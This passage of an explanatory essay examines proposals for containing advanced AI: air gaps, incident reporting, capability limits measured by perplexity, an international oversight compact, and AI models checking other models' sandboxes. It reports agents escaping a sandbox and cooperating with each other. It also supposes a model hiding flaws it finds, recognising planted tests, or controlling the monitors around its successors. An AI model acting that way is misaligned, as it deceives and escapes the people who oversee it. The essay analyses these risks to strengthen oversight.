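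The signatories want both alignment and barriers. They argue that the access a barrier permits should depend on how well people can predict the model's behaviour, and they consider that ability limited at present.

The first recommendation is the hardest to apply because the letter does not define "cyber-capable". Many commercial coding agents can find software flaws, so applying the term literally would mean disconnecting products that millions of people use. A narrow reading that covers only unreleased models and dangerous tests would be close to what OpenAI announced ten days later. Whoever writes the definition will largely decide what the recommendation covers.

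It also leaves open who would end an air gap. The international body would write standards for looser arrangements, but the signatories do not ask for it to approve individual cases, so developers might still judge for themselves whether they meet the standards. That would improve on the present, because outsiders would at least know what the developer was supposed to have done.

Mandatory reporting is probably the easiest of the three to introduce because it needs no veto and no special hardware. It would also let people compare companies, which is difficult when each one publishes incidents in its own format. A useful report would describe which barrier failed, how long the failure lasted, who noticed and who approved the restart. To write such reports, developers would have to keep detailed records of agents' actions and tool use.

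There are two main arguments against it. The first is that attackers can learn of a flaw from a detailed report before others have repaired it, which is presumably why the signatories want publication "eventually" and not at once. A confidential report to the body first, and a public one after the repairs, would mostly solve this. The second is that reporting can put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that looks hard for escapes will find more of them than a careless one and may appear less safe. Regulators could penalise concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves, and ask how many runs a company searched as well as how many escapes it found.

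Reporting after an incident also comes too late to protect the people harmed. If companies had to publish their reasons before relaxing a major barrier, outsiders could object while the barrier was still in place.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a way to deal with competition. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

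Such a limit concerns what a model is able to do rather than what it can reach, so it is not a barrier, but it would affect decisions about barriers. If nobody may pass a limit without strong containment, a company loses less by keeping its own strong.

The companies would need a common measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better predictors. If a model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>n</sub> to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>. For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

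Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute once everyone has agreed on the text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he also criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last point matters for barriers because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools and finding flaws without improving its predictions of ordinary text. In OpenAI's July incident, some of the behaviours behind the escape came from that stage of training. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still be very good at getting out of a sandbox.

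An agreement among companies would also leave them judging one another's safeguards, and all of them would gain from a lenient standard. Companies outside the agreement could ignore it. Competition law might be an obstacle too, since it does not normally let rivals agree to limit the quality of their products. Government backing would help with all three problems, and the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for roughly that.

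On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

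The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and has no power to inspect a laboratory. The compact's usefulness for barriers would depend mostly on the part about independent checks. A promise that outsiders will check an unreleased model before its developer connects it to the internet would be the first international rule on the subject. It would also be much harder to negotiate than a promise to have them check it at some point, which would change little.

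Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. This order avoids burdening only British companies, but slow negotiations could delay the domestic law.

### When AI secures AI

All these proposals assume that whoever decides can understand the evidence. That may become harder because AI systems increasingly produce the evidence. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", and considers this crucial because safeguards would then improve along with the models they restrain.

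There is a good case for using AI systems to check barriers, because people cannot read millions of lines of logs or search every program in a sandbox for flaws. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents found holes in the company's new barriers. Without the agents, those holes might have remained. Engineers can also easily trust an AI system's report of a flaw, because they can reproduce the flaw and confirm the repair.

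Relying on an AI system's report that it found nothing is much riskier. Suppose a model attacks a sandbox for a week and reports no way out. The sandbox may be sound, the model may have lacked the skill to find a flaw that its more capable successor will find, or it may have found a flaw and not reported it. The report would look the same in all three cases, but only the first supports relaxing other safeguards.

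Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two fail differently. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they may overlook the same flaws. They may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A model inspecting a barrier meant to contain a copy of itself is in an even better position to help that copy.

A developer can test its AI inspectors by planting flaws for them to find. If a model finds 48 of 50 planted flaws, its report that a system has no flaws is more credible than the same report from a model that finds only 20. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a model that recognises the test could report every planted flaw while withholding a real one. Using models from several companies would make the checks more independent, but each company would have to give a competitor's model access to the internal details of its security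 system.

The division of work also affects who holds power. A model that writes the sandbox's code, sets the monitor's thresholds and investigates alerts has much control over the barriers around its successors, even if a person signs the final approval. That comes close to controlling its own monitors, one of the powers with the strongest case for a lasting barrier.

A company could let models search for flaws and draft repairs while people kept control of the list of permitted destinations, the monitor's settings and the decision to restart. Engineers would have to review each repair, or have a small program check a proof that it was correct, before it reached the barrier. This would be slower than letting the models do everything, and the delay would be harmful during an attack. For emergencies, the company could let a model tighten a barrier by itself but require people to approve any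 loosening.
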